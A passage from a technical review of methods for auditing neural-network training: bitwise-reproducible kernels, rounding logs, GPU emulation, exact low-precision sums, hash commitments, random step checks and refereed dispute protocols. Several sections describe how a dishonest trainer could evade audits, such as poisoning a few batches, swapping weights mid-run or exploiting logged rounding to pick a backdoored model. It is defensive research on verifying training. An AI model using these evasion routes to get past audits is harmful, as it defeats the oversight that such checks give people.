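An overhead of 374% means a step takes 4.7 times as long. DistilBERT has a high overhead because its matrices are small and it uses several operations that the team had not optimised. Llama-1B has a high overhead on the T4, probably because the card has little memory. For the eight-billion-parameter Llama, the team measured the overhead only for inference (98%) and a light form of fine-tuning (126%), because the full training state did not fit on their GPUs.

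These percentages compare FP32 with FP32. Most trainers now use BF16 on the GPU's matrix units, which is many times faster than FP32. The 2025 version of RepOps supported only FP32, the format in which most hardware follows the IEEE standard, so switching to RepOps would have slowed those trainers by far more than 67%. That version also ran on only one GPU at a time.

*CertiSum* (Rhyner, Gao and colleagues, 2026) compares these libraries with later ones. It gives no overhead figure for RepDL, an FP32 library, so published figures don't show whether RepDL is faster than RepOps. It also lists EasyScale, a system for training on changing sets of GPUs, with an overhead of less than 1% on one type of GPU and 236% when results must match across types.

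### Other differences between chips

Two chips that add numbers in the same order can still get different results. Donaghy and colleagues at Gensyn, the company behind RepOps, describe what else they had to fix in later versions.

A chip can compute `sum + A[i][k] * B[k][j]` in two ways. It can multiply, round, add and round again, or it can use a fused instruction that rounds only once, at the end. For example, a computer that keeps three significant digits could calculate 1.23 × 4.56 − 5.60 either way. The exact product is 5.6088. Rounding it first gives 5.61 and an answer of 0.01, while the fused instruction subtracts 5.60 from 5.6088 and gets 0.0088. Compilers choose between the two methods, sometimes differently for different chips, so RepOps forbids fusion everywhere.

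Chips also differ in how they treat numbers very close to zero, which floating-point formats can store only with reduced precision. Ordinary processors and Nvidia GPUs keep these numbers by default, while Apple's GPUs replace them with zero. RepOps makes every chip replace them with zero, since Apple's GPUs can't keep them. According to Donaghy and colleagues, all machines generally have to copy the behaviour of the least capable one.

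Even averaging can give different results on different hardware. To divide a gradient by 6, a CPU performs a division, but an Nvidia GPU multiplies by a rounded value of one sixth, so the last bit may differ. RepOps makes both multiply by the same stored constant. It also replaces the chip makers' random number generators with a counter-based one.

### From one GPU to a cluster

The 2026 version of RepOps supports int8 (8-bit integers) and BF16 as well as FP32, and runs on Nvidia and Apple GPUs and on x86 and ARM processors. Donaghy and colleagues used it to train OPEN-1B, a model with 1.6 billion parameters, on 400 billion tokens. The run took 27.8 days on six machines with eight H100s each.

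An auditor with a single device replays a step by doing the work of all 48 GPUs in turn. The device has to add their gradients in the same order as the cluster did. Inside each machine, the cluster adds the eight gradients one after another, from the first GPU to the eighth. It then combines the totals $m_1$ to $m_6$ of the six machines as

$$\big((m_1+m_2)+(m_3+m_4)\big)+(m_5+m_6)$$

The auditor's program adds two totals as soon as it has a matching pair, so it never has to store all six.

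Most of the matrix multiplications in OPEN-1B use int8, partly for speed. Integers add without rounding, so each chip's matrix units can add them in whatever order they like and still get the same result. The only danger is overflow, which is remote here. A product of two 8-bit integers is at most 16,384, so even a sum over all 16,384 tokens in a GPU's share of the work stays below 270 million, and the 32-bit running total can hold about 2.1 billion. BF16 sums do not have this property, and RepOps runs them much more slowly:

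| Software | Tokens per second on one machine | Tokens per second on six machines |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PyTorch, BF16 | 288,000 | 1,136,000 |
| RepOps, int8 | 42,100 | 217,500 |
| RepOps, BF16 | 23,600 | 129,100 |

On one machine, ordinary PyTorch is 12.2 times as fast as the BF16 version and 6.8 times as fast as the int8 version. On six machines, it is only 5.2 times as fast as the int8 version, mainly because the cluster's slow network held PyTorch back more. With a fast network, the ratio should be closer to 6.8. These timings leave out hashing, which added about 6 seconds to every step of the real run, and a typical step took 28 seconds for most of that run.

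Using int8 also affected the model. Donaghy and colleagues trained the same architecture on the same data in ordinary BF16, and after 400 billion tokens the two losses differed by about 0.2 nats, presumably with BF16 lower. At that difference, the worse model gives the correct next token about 18% less probability on average.

The evidence that OPEN-1B can be audited comes from its developer. The run stopped and restarted several times, and the team compared the hashes of repeated steps with the earlier ones, which tests the cluster only against itself. Rhyner and colleagues point out that Donaghy and colleagues claim the same result for any number of devices but report no replay on a different number. Donaghy and colleagues also don't report how long a replay takes on one device. The speed of a single machine suggests that one H100 would need about 15 minutes for a typical step and almost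 two and a half years for the whole run. A laptop would take much longer.

Bitwise agreement also can't reveal a mistake in the shared library. The OPEN-1B team found during development that its int8 attention kernel returned a gradient of zero for every query. A trainer and an auditor who both used that kernel would have computed identical wrong gradients. Donaghy and colleagues call RepOps proprietary, so it matters whether an auditor is allowed to inspect its kernels as well as run them.

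### Recording the close calls

With rounding logs, each chip can add numbers in its own order. Srivastava and colleagues rely on the fact that reordering additions changes the last digits first. If the trainer and the auditor both compute in FP64, which has 29 more mantissa bits than FP32, and round the output of every layer to FP32, the differences should disappear before they grow.

This nearly works. It fails when the exact result lies close to the midpoint between two FP32 numbers, because two chips may then round in opposite directions. Srivastava and colleagues tested rounding alone, and the models still diverged. In their full method, the trainer therefore records which way the close calls went:

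1. The trainer computes a layer in FP64, in the forward or the backward pass.
2. For every output, the trainer writes "up", "down" or "ignore" in a log, then rounds the output to FP32.
3. The auditor computes the same layer on another chip and rounds too.
4. If the auditor rounded up where the log has "down", or down where it has "up", the auditor switches to the other neighbour.

With whole numbers standing in for FP32 numbers, the trainer logs a rounding direction only if a value lies more than 0.4 from the number it rounds to. Between 10 and 11, those are the values less than 0.1 from the midpoint, 10.5.

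| Trainer's value | Trainer rounds to | Log entry | Auditor's value | Auditor's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10.499 | 10 | down | 10.501 | 11, corrected to 10 |
| 10.502 | 11 | up | 10.498 | 10, corrected to 11 |
| 10.001 | 10 | ignore | 9.999 | 10 |

The last row shows why the threshold of 0.4 is necessary. The trainer rounded 10.001 down to 10. If the log had "down" there, the auditor would have rounded 9.999 down to 9, when ordinary rounding would have given 10, matching the trainer.

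If two chips never differ by more than $d$, the threshold must be at least $d$. Otherwise, an auditor whose value lies on the other side of a whole number could follow a logged direction to the wrong result. The threshold must also be at most $0.5-d$, or the trainer could fail to log a genuine close call. Srivastava and colleagues require only that the difference be smaller than the gap between neighbouring numbers and smaller than twice the threshold, which is not quite enough under their own rules. With a threshold of 0.4, for example, a trainer with the value 10.45 logs "down", and an auditor with 9.95 then rounds down to 9 instead of 10, although the values differ by only 0.5. Chips rarely differ by that much, but anyone who implements the method should use the stricter limits.

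### What the logs cost

With this method, all pairs of the three GPUs produced exactly the same weights for both ResNet-50 and GPT-2.

| | ResNet-50 | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Step without rounding or logging | 24 s | 8 s |
| Trainer's step | 28 s | 11 s |
| Auditor's step | 31 s | 13.5 s |
| Log per step, one byte per entry | 456 MB | 92 MB |
| Log per step, packed and compressed | 91–96 MB | 18–20 MB |
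| Corrections the auditor makes per step | about 25 | about 21 |

The trainer needs 1.2 to 1.4 times as long as the baseline, and the auditor 1.3 to 1.7 times. But the baseline is oddly slow, because a GPT-2 step covered only 512 tokens, which a GPU like the RTX 2080 Ti should process in well under a second in FP32. The baseline may already include the cost of FP64, which the RTX 2080 Ti computes at 1/32 of its FP32 speed. If so, the trainer's slowdown compared with ordinary training could be much larger than 1.4 times.

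The logs also take a lot of storage. One epoch of GPT-2 on the 1.1-million-token Shakespeare text takes about 2,150 steps and produces 39 to 43 GB of logs, roughly 90 times the size of the model. An epoch of ResNet-50 takes 782 steps and produces 71 to 75 GB, and the full hundred epochs need more than 7 TB. The log grows with the number of tokens, because the trainer makes an entry for every output of every layer. OPEN-1B was trained on 400 billion tokens. At GPT-2's rate of about 35 KB per token, its log would fill 14 petabytes, and a larger network would log more per token.

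The auditor needs only about one log entry in 4 million for GPT-2 and one in 18 million for ResNet-50, but the trainer can't tell which ones without knowing what the auditor's chip will compute. Srivastava and colleagues instead shrink the log by packing five entries into one byte, which works because each entry has only three possible values. They also use a higher threshold, which turns more entries into "ignore", and long runs of identical entries compress well.

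They also tried rounding more coarsely, to FP32 numbers whose last few mantissa bits are zero. With the last five bits set to zero, neighbouring numbers are 32 times as far apart, close calls are rarer, and the auditor needed no corrections in either task. The models performed about as well, though training took longer. Dropping the log would still be risky, because an average of zero corrections over the measured steps does not rule out a close call in a run of many thousands of steps, and a single one is enough to prevent an exact match.

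### Objections to rounding logs

Arun and colleagues object that nothing guarantees the errors will stay within the spare bits of the higher precision. Measurements by Srivastava and colleagues give this some support. For each kind of layer, they searched for the highest threshold that still caught every close call they had observed. It was 0.499 of the gap between FP32 numbers for normalization layers, but only 0.305 for a convolution. For the convolution, one GPU's result must therefore have been about a fifth of a gap from the midpoint while another GPU's result lay on the far side. Ordinary rounding noise in FP64 should be many thousands of times smaller than that. The larger difference probably comes from cancellation. When large terms almost cancel, the result is small but the error is still in proportion to the large terms. Stronger cancellation could make the difference too large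 for any threshold to handle.

Arun and colleagues also object to the precision. Trainers use 16-bit formats to save time and memory, and a method that needs FP64 gives up both. (They describe the log of 18 MB per step as belonging to a GPT-2 of 1.5 billion parameters. The model had 117 million, so the log is larger for its size than they suggest.)

Srivastava and colleagues raise another problem with their own method. Because the auditor copies some of the trainer's rounding decisions, the trainer has some influence over the result. A trainer who knows the auditor's GPU can find the $n$ places where the auditor's values are close to a rounding midpoint, consider the $2^n$ models that different rounding would give, and choose one with a property they want.

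Srivastava and colleagues reply that the trainer can't use this to plant a particular backdoor. They argue that all these models come from the correct data and settings, that close calls are rare, and that GPU noise moves the weights far less than a change of data order does. This is persuasive for planned changes, but the rarity of close calls is a weak reason, because twenty in one step already allow about a million combinations. The trainer is limited by having to train a model to find out what it does, just as when trying out seeds. Srivastava and colleagues leave a full analysis to future work.

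Their argument also assumes that the auditor copies the trainer's rounding only near a midpoint, but their published correction rule doesn't check this. If a dishonest trainer logs "down" for a value of 9.999, the auditor rounds it to 9, although no honest chip could have done so. An auditor can prevent this by rejecting any correction to a value that is further from a midpoint than two chips' results could plausibly differ. Counting the corrections also helps, since an honest GPT-2 step needs about 20, not thousands.

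### Imitating the trainer's chip

Fixed-order kernels and rounding logs both slow the trainer down. *Hawkeye* leaves all the extra work to the auditor, who reproduces the trainer's GPU arithmetic on a CPU. The trainer keeps using Nvidia's fast kernels, and the auditor only needs to know which GPU the trainer used.

The matrix units, which Nvidia calls Tensor Cores, are the difficult part. One instruction multiplies two tiles of 16 by 16 numbers and adds the result to a third tile. Each entry of the output is the sum of 16 products and the running total from earlier tiles. *Hawkeye* worked out how the unit adds these 17 terms by feeding it numbers for which different designs would give different answers.

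To find the order of addition, they pick a group of the 17 terms and set half of the group to $2^{20}$ and the other half to $-2^{20}$, so that the group sums to zero. They set every other term to $2^{-20}$. They then run the same sum with the group set to zero and compare the results. If the unit adds up the group before adding any other term, the large terms cancel and the two results match. If it adds a tiny term together with the large ones, the tiny term is lost because the sum doesn't have enough bits to hold both, and the results differ. They tried every possible group.

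On Ampere chips such as the A100, the only group of more than one term that passed was the running total with the first eight products. The unit therefore adds the running total and products 1 to 8 in one stage, then adds products 9 to 16 to the result in a second stage. Hopper chips such as the H100 add the running total and all 16 products in a single stage.

This is enough to make two correct chips give different results. Suppose product 1 is $2^{20}$, product 2 is $-2^{20}$, product 9 is $2^{-20}$, and all the others are zero. According to the recovered design, an Ampere chip cancels the two large products in its first stage and adds $2^{-20}$ to zero in the second, which gives $2^{-20}$. A Hopper chip aligns all the terms with the largest one. The small product would have to shift 40 binary places to the right, past the last bit the adder keeps, so the result is 0.

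*Hawkeye* measures the adder's internal width by adding 1, −1 and $2^{-c}$, and raising $c$ until the sum becomes zero. On Ampere, the last nonzero sum was $2^{-24}$. The paper gives the internal width as 24 bits for Ampere and 25 for Hopper.

Further tests show that the chip cuts off the digits that don't fit. With the same 1 and −1 in place, a term of three quarters of the smallest surviving unit came out as 0, whereas rounding to the nearest value would have given a full unit. A negative term of half a unit also came out as 0, so the chip doesn't always round down either. It also cuts off extra digits when it converts the finished sum to the output format. A CPU program that used ordinary addition, which rounds to the nearest value, would therefore get different bits even if it added in the right order.

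The team repeated the tests for BF16 on Ampere and found the same structure. They also found that a sum can grow larger than any FP32 number during a stage and still come back into range without harm. Ada Lovelace chips have the same structure as Ampere.

### How far the imitation reaches

The team turned these findings into simulators and compared them with real chips on 100,000 randomly generated tiles. All results matched to the last bit. Random tiles test ordinary arithmetic well, but they may miss some rare cases, which a dishonest trainer could look for. The targeted tests of very small and very large numbers reduce that risk without removing it.

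*Hawkeye* reproduces matrix multiplications but, as of its publication in 2026, did not extend its simulators to a whole model. Attention and convolution kernels divide the work in their own ways, which an auditor would have to recover, along with the order in which a kernel processes the tiles of a large matrix. The paper also leaves training across many GPUs and support for chips from other makers to future work.

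The method can't replace deterministic settings either. A simulator can copy how a matrix unit adds 17 numbers, but if the trainer's kernel uses atomic additions, the simulator can't recover the order in which the threads finished. The trainer still has to accept the few per cent overhead of deterministic training.

*Hawkeye*'s simulator took between 41 and 53 seconds to multiply two 4,096 by 4,096 matrices on an Apple M4 Pro CPU, depending on the number format and the chip it simulated. An A100 can do the same multiplication in about half a millisecond. Training is usually estimated to take six arithmetic operations per weight per token, so at the CPU's speed, the matrix multiplications alone would take about 17 hours to train a seven-billion-parameter model on one text of 4,096 tokens. *Hawkeye* argues that slow simulation is acceptable because auditors reproduce a computation only once.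 That is true for a single multiplication, but auditing a training step with thousands of texts would require a much faster simulator. *Hawkeye* suggests a GPU version that uses integer arithmetic.

### Sums that need no rounding

Rhyner and colleagues point out that low-precision training on chips from different makers can produce different bits even when the order of operations is fixed, because the chips' matrix units round intermediate results differently. Their method, CertiSum, avoids the problem by looking for sums that need no rounding.

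It works with MXFP4, a format that stores each number in four bits and gives every block of 32 numbers a common scale, which is a power of two. Apart from the scale, a number can only be 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 or 6, or the negative of one of these. In units of one half, these are whole numbers up to 12, so a product of two is a whole number up to 144. The chip adds the products in FP32, which holds every whole number up to $2^{24}$ exactly. As long as

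$$\sum_k |a_k b_k| < 2^{24}$$

where $a_k$ and $b_k$ are the two rows written as whole numbers, no partial sum can ever need rounding, whatever the order. If all blocks have the same scale, that allows for more than 116,000 products. If the scales vary, the whole numbers get larger. With products up to 1,024 times as large, the worst case allows only 113.

CertiSum collects a few statistics about each row while it converts the numbers to MXFP4. It uses them to check whether the sum for each output is guaranteed to be exact. If it is, CertiSum keeps the result from the chip's fast matrix unit, and otherwise it recomputes that output with a slower, exact method. In a 200-step training run, 99.2% of the matrix outputs fitted within the 24 bits. However, CertiSum sends attention and almost all weight gradients straight to exact kernels, and together these operations make up 46 to 68% of the arithmetic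 in a step's matrix multiplications.

Rhyner and colleagues trained the eight-billion-parameter Qwen3 for 200 steps on AMD's MI350X and on Nvidia's GB200, and the complete training states matched bit for bit. On the AMD chips, the states also matched when the team split the work among the GPUs in different ways. With CertiSum, each step took 11.8 to 60.5% longer than in ordinary MXFP4 training for large inputs and 15.4 to 77.3% longer for small ones. For large inputs, CertiSum was still faster than the team's BF16 training.

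These overheads are much smaller than those of RepOps and were measured on larger models than OPEN-1B, but only on the AMD chips. The method works only for trainers who are willing to use a four-bit format and auditors whose chips support it. It also requires matrix units to return the exact sum whenever it fits. The format's specification doesn't guarantee this, because it lets chip makers choose the precision and order of the additions. Tests like those in *Hawkeye* could check it for each new chip.

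### Who pays

| Method | Cost to the trainer | Cost to the auditor | What has to be in place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-order kernels | 5.2 to 6.8 times the time of ordinary BF16 training (OPEN-1B) | The same slow kernels, for every step replayed | The same library on both sides |
| Rounding logs | At least 1.2 to 1.4 times the time, and about 40 GB of logs per GPT-2 epoch | At least 1.3 to 1.7 times the time, and a copy of the logs | FP64 on both sides, and a known limit on how far chips differ |
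| Emulation | Only the cost of deterministic settings | About 50 seconds of CPU time per large multiplication | A tested model of the trainer's chip and kernels |
| Exact sums | 12 to 77% on top of ordinary MXFP4 training | The same overhead, for every step replayed | Chips that support MXFP4 on both sides |

Fixed-order kernels, rounding logs and exact sums add overhead to every training step, even if nobody audits the run. That can be worth it for a small model built to be checked, such as OPEN-1B. A company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on one run is unlikely to pay five times as much, though it might accept paying 12% more if it already trains in four-bit precision.

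Emulation adds no overhead until somebody audits the run, but then it is by far the slowest method. It makes sense if the parties can first narrow their disagreement to a single matrix multiplication, as some dispute procedures allow. An auditor who wants to replay whole training steps is better off if the trainer used fixed-order kernels or exact sums.

The trainer has to choose a rounding log or fixed-order sums before training, because neither can be added to a finished run. A simulator could be written years later and still reproduce the arithmetic of an old run, provided that the run was deterministic and the trainer kept the checkpoints, the inputs, and the exact versions of the kernels.

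## Committing to a run, sampling its steps and settling disputes

If the trainer and the auditor get the same bits whenever they compute the same training step, the auditor can check any step by loading the state before it, running the step, and comparing the hash of the result with the trainer's. Checking every step takes as much computation as the original training, but an auditor can avoid most of that work by checking a random sample. If a second party has already repeated the whole run and got a different result, a referee can find out who is wrong by recomputing a single operation. Both methods work only if the trainer has committed to the run before anyone asks questions about it.

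### What to commit to, and when

In the proposal by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, the trainer publishes one hash before training starts:

$$h_{\text{commit}} = H\big(H(\text{spec}) \,\|\, R_{\text{data}} \,\|\, R_{W_0}\big)$$

Here $R_{\text{data}}$ and $R_{W_0}$ are the roots of Merkle trees over the dataset and the initial weights. The specification describes one complete training step, including the layers and their sizes, the number formats, how the GPUs exchange data, the batch size and the seeds. Instead of committing to a seed, which could be hand-picked, the trainer should commit to the rule that produces it and to a future beacon round.

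Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues see no need for a separate commitment to the code, because their cryptographic proof checks the arithmetic in the specification. But an auditor who replays steps needs the program that actually ran, so in that case the commitment should cover the code, the container, the saved kernel choices, the exact GPU model and the division of work among the GPUs.

A Merkle tree with one example per leaf lets the trainer show one batch without revealing the rest of the dataset. For a dataset of a billion examples, each path to the root has 30 hashes of 32 bytes, so the paths for a batch of 1,024 examples take up about 1 MB.

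During training, the trainer hashes the state after each step and links the hashes into a chain:

$$c_t = H(c_{t-1} \,\|\, h_t)$$

where $h_t$ is the hash of the state after step $t$. Changing any earlier state would change every later link. The trainer publishes the newest link at regular intervals, in a place where others can confirm the date. A trainer who published only one commitment at the end could take months to construct a false history. With hourly commitments, they would have to construct it while the run was going on.

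The auditor must choose which steps to check only after the trainer has committed to the run, or the trainer could compute just those steps honestly. In the scheme by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, the auditor signs the last link of the chain to freeze it, and only then reveals the seed that selects the checks. This seed must be separate from the training seed, which the trainer knows.

Hashing at every step need not slow training much. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose hashing six tensors per layer while training continues on the same GPU. They put the overhead at 1.6 to 3.3% with a simple kernel and estimate 0.5 to 1.5% with an optimised one.

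### How much to store

The hashes of a million steps fill only 32 MB, but the states they were computed from are much larger. The weights of a 405-billion-parameter model take up 810 GB in BF16, which uses two bytes per number. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues want the trainer to keep the weights from the latest 100 steps, which would take 81 TB. They consider this modest compared with the storage that large clusters already have.

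Repeating a whole step also requires the optimizer state. If the trainer keeps the weights and Adam's two running averages in 32 bits, each weight needs 12 bytes. The BF16 weights don't need separate storage, since anyone can get them by rounding the 32-bit weights.

| What the trainer keeps | BF16 weights only | Weights and optimizer state |
|---|---|---|
| One step | 810 GB | 4.86 TB |
| The latest 100 steps | 81 TB | 486 TB |
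| Every 1,000th step of a million | 810 TB | 4.86 PB |
| Every step of a million | 810 PB | 4,860 PB |

If the trainer keeps only the states from the latest 100 steps and each step takes ten seconds, the auditor has less than 17 minutes to request a state before the trainer deletes it. To show an older state, the trainer has to rerun training from an earlier checkpoint, which works only if the run is deterministic and the records are complete.

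The spacing of the permanent checkpoints determines how many steps the trainer must replay. With a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, the trainer replays about 500 steps on average to reach a randomly chosen step. For 300 random checks, that comes to about 150,000 steps, or 15% of a million-step run, and less if some of the chosen steps share a checkpoint. Keeping a checkpoint every 100 steps reduces the replay to 1.5% of the run but raises the storage to 48.6 PB.

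Sending one 4.86 TB state over a 100-gigabit connection takes about six and a half minutes, so sending 300 takes about 32 hours. An auditor could avoid the transfer by working on machines in the trainer's data centre, but would then have to trust those machines.

### Checking random steps

To check step $t$, the auditor does three things:

1. The auditor gets the state after step $t-1$ from the trainer and checks that its hash is $h_{t-1}$.
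2. The auditor gets the minibatch and its Merkle paths, and checks that these are the examples the committed data order prescribes for step $t$.
3. The auditor runs the step and checks that the hash of the result is $h_t$.

If a fraction $f$ of the steps are false and the auditor checks $m$ steps at random, the chance of finding at least one false step is

$$1-(1-f)^m$$

For a run of a million steps, this gives:

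| False steps | 300 checks | 3,000 checks | 30,000 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 (1%) | 95% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 100 (0.01%) | 3% | 26% | 95% |
| 1 (0.0001%) | 0.03% | 0.3% | 3% |

An auditor who checks steps at random needs about $3/f$ checks for a 95% chance of finding a false one, where $f$ is the fraction of steps that are false. This formula doesn't work if only one step in a million-step run is false, because it gives 3 million checks, which is more than the number of steps. The auditor then has to check 950,000 steps, which is nearly a full rerun.

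Random sampling therefore works well against a trainer who skipped a large part of the training or used different data throughout. It works badly against small, targeted changes. A trainer who slips poisoned examples into 100 of a million batches has a 97% chance of getting past 300 checks. (If the poisoned examples are in the declared dataset, no number of checks will help, because all the steps are genuine.)

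One false step can also do harm out of proportion to its share of the run. In a run of one million steps, a trainer could train honestly for 600,000 steps, replace the weights with those of a completely different model, and continue honestly from there, and every step except the replacement would pass a check.

An auditor can guard against this by also looking for sudden jumps in the weights. In the Proof-of-Learning scheme by Jia and colleagues, the auditor re-executes the parts of the run where the weights changed most, on the assumption that honest updates are usually small. A trainer could spread the replacement over 10,000 steps so that no single change stands out, but then 1% of the steps would be false and 300 random checks would probably find one. Looking for jumps doesn't help against a trainer who can get what they want from one small change.

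Sampling can also reduce the computation needed to check a single step, with the same weakness. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose that the auditor check 4,605 random entries of the result of each matrix multiplication. If at least 1% of the entries are wrong, the chance of missing all of them is at most about $10^{-20}$. But if only one entry of a 16,384 by 16,384 matrix is wrong, the auditor has a 0.002% chance of finding it.

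### Two computers and a referee

An auditor who repeats the whole run will notice even one false step, because the final hashes won't match. But outsiders can't tell from the two hashes whether the trainer or the auditor is wrong. A referee could find out by repeating the run, but the client hired a trainer because it lacks the computing power to do that itself.

Canetti, Riva and Rothblum (2011), in *Practical delegation of computation using multiple servers*, described a method they call refereed delegation, which works for any computation that can be done efficiently. A client with a weak computer gives the same job to several servers and is guaranteed the right answer if at least one of them is honest. A longer version, *Refereed delegation of computation* (2013), describes a prototype that handled ordinary Windows programs on commercial cloud servers.

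If two parties start from the same state and end in different ones, they must have diverged at some step, which the referee finds by binary search. For a run of 8,000 steps, the referee first asks both parties for the hash of their state after step 4,000. If the hashes match, the disagreement began later, and the referee next asks about step 6,000. If they differ, it began earlier, and the referee next asks about step 2,000. After at most 13 questions, the referee has two consecutive steps, with hashes that match after the first and differ after the second. The referee then carries out only the second step.

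Lying during the search doesn't help a dishonest party. Whatever hashes it sends, the search ends at a step where both parties accept the starting state but dispute the result. The honest party has computed this step correctly, so the other party's result must be wrong.

In an ordinary program, one step is a single processor instruction, and the referee can carry it out without a copy of the computer's memory. Nehab and Teixeira (2022) explain in *Permissionless Refereed Tournaments* that the state hash is the root of a Merkle tree over the memory. One party sends the few values that the instruction reads or changes, along with their Merkle paths. The referee checks the paths, performs the instruction, and computes the new root. The referee's work therefore grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps and of the memory size.

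### The verification game

Teutsch and Reitwießner arrived at the same idea independently while working on blockchains. A blockchain is a public ledger that many computers maintain together. All of them repeat every calculation, so each calculation must be very small. *A scalable verification solution for blockchains* (2017) describes a "verification game" in which a solver posts a result, a challenger disputes it, and the blockchain's computers settle the dispute.

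In each round, the solver posts $c$ hashes, evenly spaced over the disputed part of the computation, instead of just one. The challenger names the first wrong hash, and the next round covers only the steps between that hash and the one before it. For a computation of $t$ steps, this takes $\log t / \log c$ rounds. A party who misses a deadline loses immediately.

More hashes per round mean fewer rounds but more data. *BitVMX* (2024), a design for settling such disputes on Bitcoin, gives the number of rounds needed for $2^{32}$ (about 4.3 billion) steps: 32 if each round splits the disputed part in two, 16 if it splits it in four, and 8 if it splits it in sixteen.

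Teutsch and Reitwießner illustrate the game with matrix multiplication, which makes up most of the arithmetic in training. Suppose the solver claims that one entry of the product is 17. The entry comes from the row (2, 3, 1) and the column (4, 1, 5), so the right answer is 8 + 3 + 5 = 16. The challenger names the entry and lists the running totals 0, 8, 11 and 16. The judges check only that the list starts at 0 and does not end at 17. The solver must now point to a running total that doesn't follow from the one before it, and loses because there isn't one.

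If the solver had correctly claimed 16 and the challenger had falsely listed 0, 8, 12 and 17, the solver would point to the 12. The judges would compute 8 + 3 × 1 = 11 and reject the challenge. Either way, the judges do at most one multiplication and one addition, however large the matrices are. With floating-point numbers, both parties also have to agree on the order of addition, or their running totals could differ even if neither made a mistake.

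Srivastava and colleagues apply the game to training. The trainer and the auditor each build a Merkle tree over the hashes of their checkpoints, then compare the trees from the root down to find the first checkpoint that differs. The judge must then settle a dispute over all the training between two checkpoints, which could be a whole epoch. A language model may see its data only once, in which case one epoch is the entire run. The checkpoints must then be much closer together, or the judge needs a way to narrow the dispute further.

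### How Verde finds the disputed step

Verde, the protocol by Arun and colleagues, narrows a training dispute in two phases. It first finds the training step where the parties diverged, then the operation within that step.

A plain binary search works poorly for the first phase because the hashes are tiny but computing them requires retraining. If the parties have stored only the initial state, they have to retrain 4,000 of 8,000 steps for the first comparison, 2,000 for the second, 1,000 for the third, and so on, which adds up to almost the whole run. In Verde, the trainers save checkpoints at regular intervals during training and send the referee all the checkpoint hashes at once. They then retrain only the disputed interval, saving checkpoints closer together.

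Suppose that two trainers each run 8,000 steps with 20 checkpoints per level, and their results first differ at step 5,347.

| Round | What each trainer reruns | How often they hash | Last match | First difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | Every 400 steps | 5,200 | 5,600 |
| 2 | Steps 5,201 to 5,600 | Every 20 steps | 5,340 | 5,360 |
| 3 | Steps 5,341 to 5,360 | Every step | 5,346 | 5,347 |

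Each trainer repeats 400 steps and then 20, which is 5.25% of the run. In general, $N$ checkpoints per level mean repeating a fraction

$$\frac{1}{N}+\frac{1}{N^2}+\frac{1}{N^3}+\cdots$$

of the training. With 100 checkpoints, the intervals in this example are 80 steps long, and the trainers repeat just 1% of the run.

Storing the weights of an eight-billion-parameter model in FP32 takes 640 GB for 20 checkpoints and 3.2 TB for 100. Arun and colleagues give similar figures, but they also count only the weights. Including Adam's running averages triples the storage required.

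### How Verde finds the disputed operation

The referee could settle the dispute by running step 5,347, but this would require a full checkpoint and enough memory to train the model. Arun and colleagues therefore divide the step further. They describe it as a graph whose nodes are single operations, such as a matrix multiplication or the update of one layer's weights. The graph covers the forward pass, the backward pass and the optimizer, and puts the operations in a fixed order. For each node, a trainer records the operation, the node's connections to other nodes, and the hashes of all input and output tensors.

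In Verde, the hash of a checkpoint is the root of a Merkle tree over the nodes of the step that produced the checkpoint. In the second phase, both trainers send the hashes of all the nodes in the disputed step. The referee first checks that each list produces the checkpoint hash that trainer gave in the first phase, so neither trainer can change its claim between phases. The referee then finds the first node where the two lists differ and asks both trainers to reveal its contents. The referee's next step depends on which part of the contents differs.

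In the first case, the trainers disagree about the structure of the graph. One of them may have left out a dropout layer or connected two layers wrongly. The referee can tell who is wrong without computing anything, because it knows which model the client asked for.

In case 2, the trainers disagree about an input. If the input is a weight or part of the optimizer state, it comes from the checkpoint before the step, whose hash both trainers have already agreed on. The referee asks each trainer for a Merkle path from their version of the input to this hash, which only the honest trainer can provide. If the input comes from an earlier operation in the same step, the referee looks at that operation's record, which contains the hash of the correct output. Both trainers agree on this record because the disputed node is the first that differs. If the input is a minibatch, the referee can consult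 the training data, which Verde makes available to the referee.

In case 3, the trainers agree on the operation and its inputs but claim different outputs. This is the only case where the referee has to do any of the model's arithmetic. The referee gets the input tensors, checks them against the agreed hashes, runs the operation and compares the result with both claims.

Recomputing one operation takes about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model, according to Arun and colleagues. The largest operation in most language models, multiplying queries and keys in attention, can be split into matrix-vector products that need only dozens of megabytes each. If that is still too much for the referee, the trainers can split the operation further, at the extreme into one multiplication and one addition, as in the verification game.

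Arun and colleagues implemented the protocol in PyTorch. They published timings for hashing and for the reproducible kernels in RepOps, but not for a complete dispute. The figure of about 5% is therefore calculated rather than measured, and it excludes the time spent loading checkpoints and waiting for answers.

### More than two trainers

With more than two trainers, Arun and colleagues suggest settling disputes in pairs or as a tournament, and treating all trainers with the same final result as one. Nehab and Teixeira show that this grouping is risky if the trainers have committed only to their final result. A saboteur can submit the correct final hash, be grouped with an honest trainer, and represent both of them in a dispute. If the saboteur then deliberately gives wrong answers, the honest trainer loses despite having a correct model.

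They solve this by having each party commit to the hashes of all its intermediate states before the dispute begins. Parties count as a team only if their whole histories match, and the referee can check every answer against the team's commitment. In a test with a ten-billion-instruction program, one honest party defeated 300 dishonest ones in 128 minutes. Hashing every instruction would have been too slow, so the parties hashed their state at wide intervals and committed to more closely spaced hashes only where there was a dispute. Teams can split at that point, because members who agreed on the widely spaced hashes may disagree on the new ones. A training dispute with several parties could work the same way, using Verde's levels of checkpoints.

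### What refereed delegation assumes

Refereed delegation needs at least one honest trainer. If all the trainers are dishonest, Verde eliminates all but one of them and accepts the last one's false result. Trainers who make the same mistake have no dispute to settle. Arun and colleagues warn that trainers might collude or suffer the same fault, for example because they rent machines in the same data centre. Trainers should also exchange commitments before they reveal any hashes, or a lazy one could skip the work and copy another's results.

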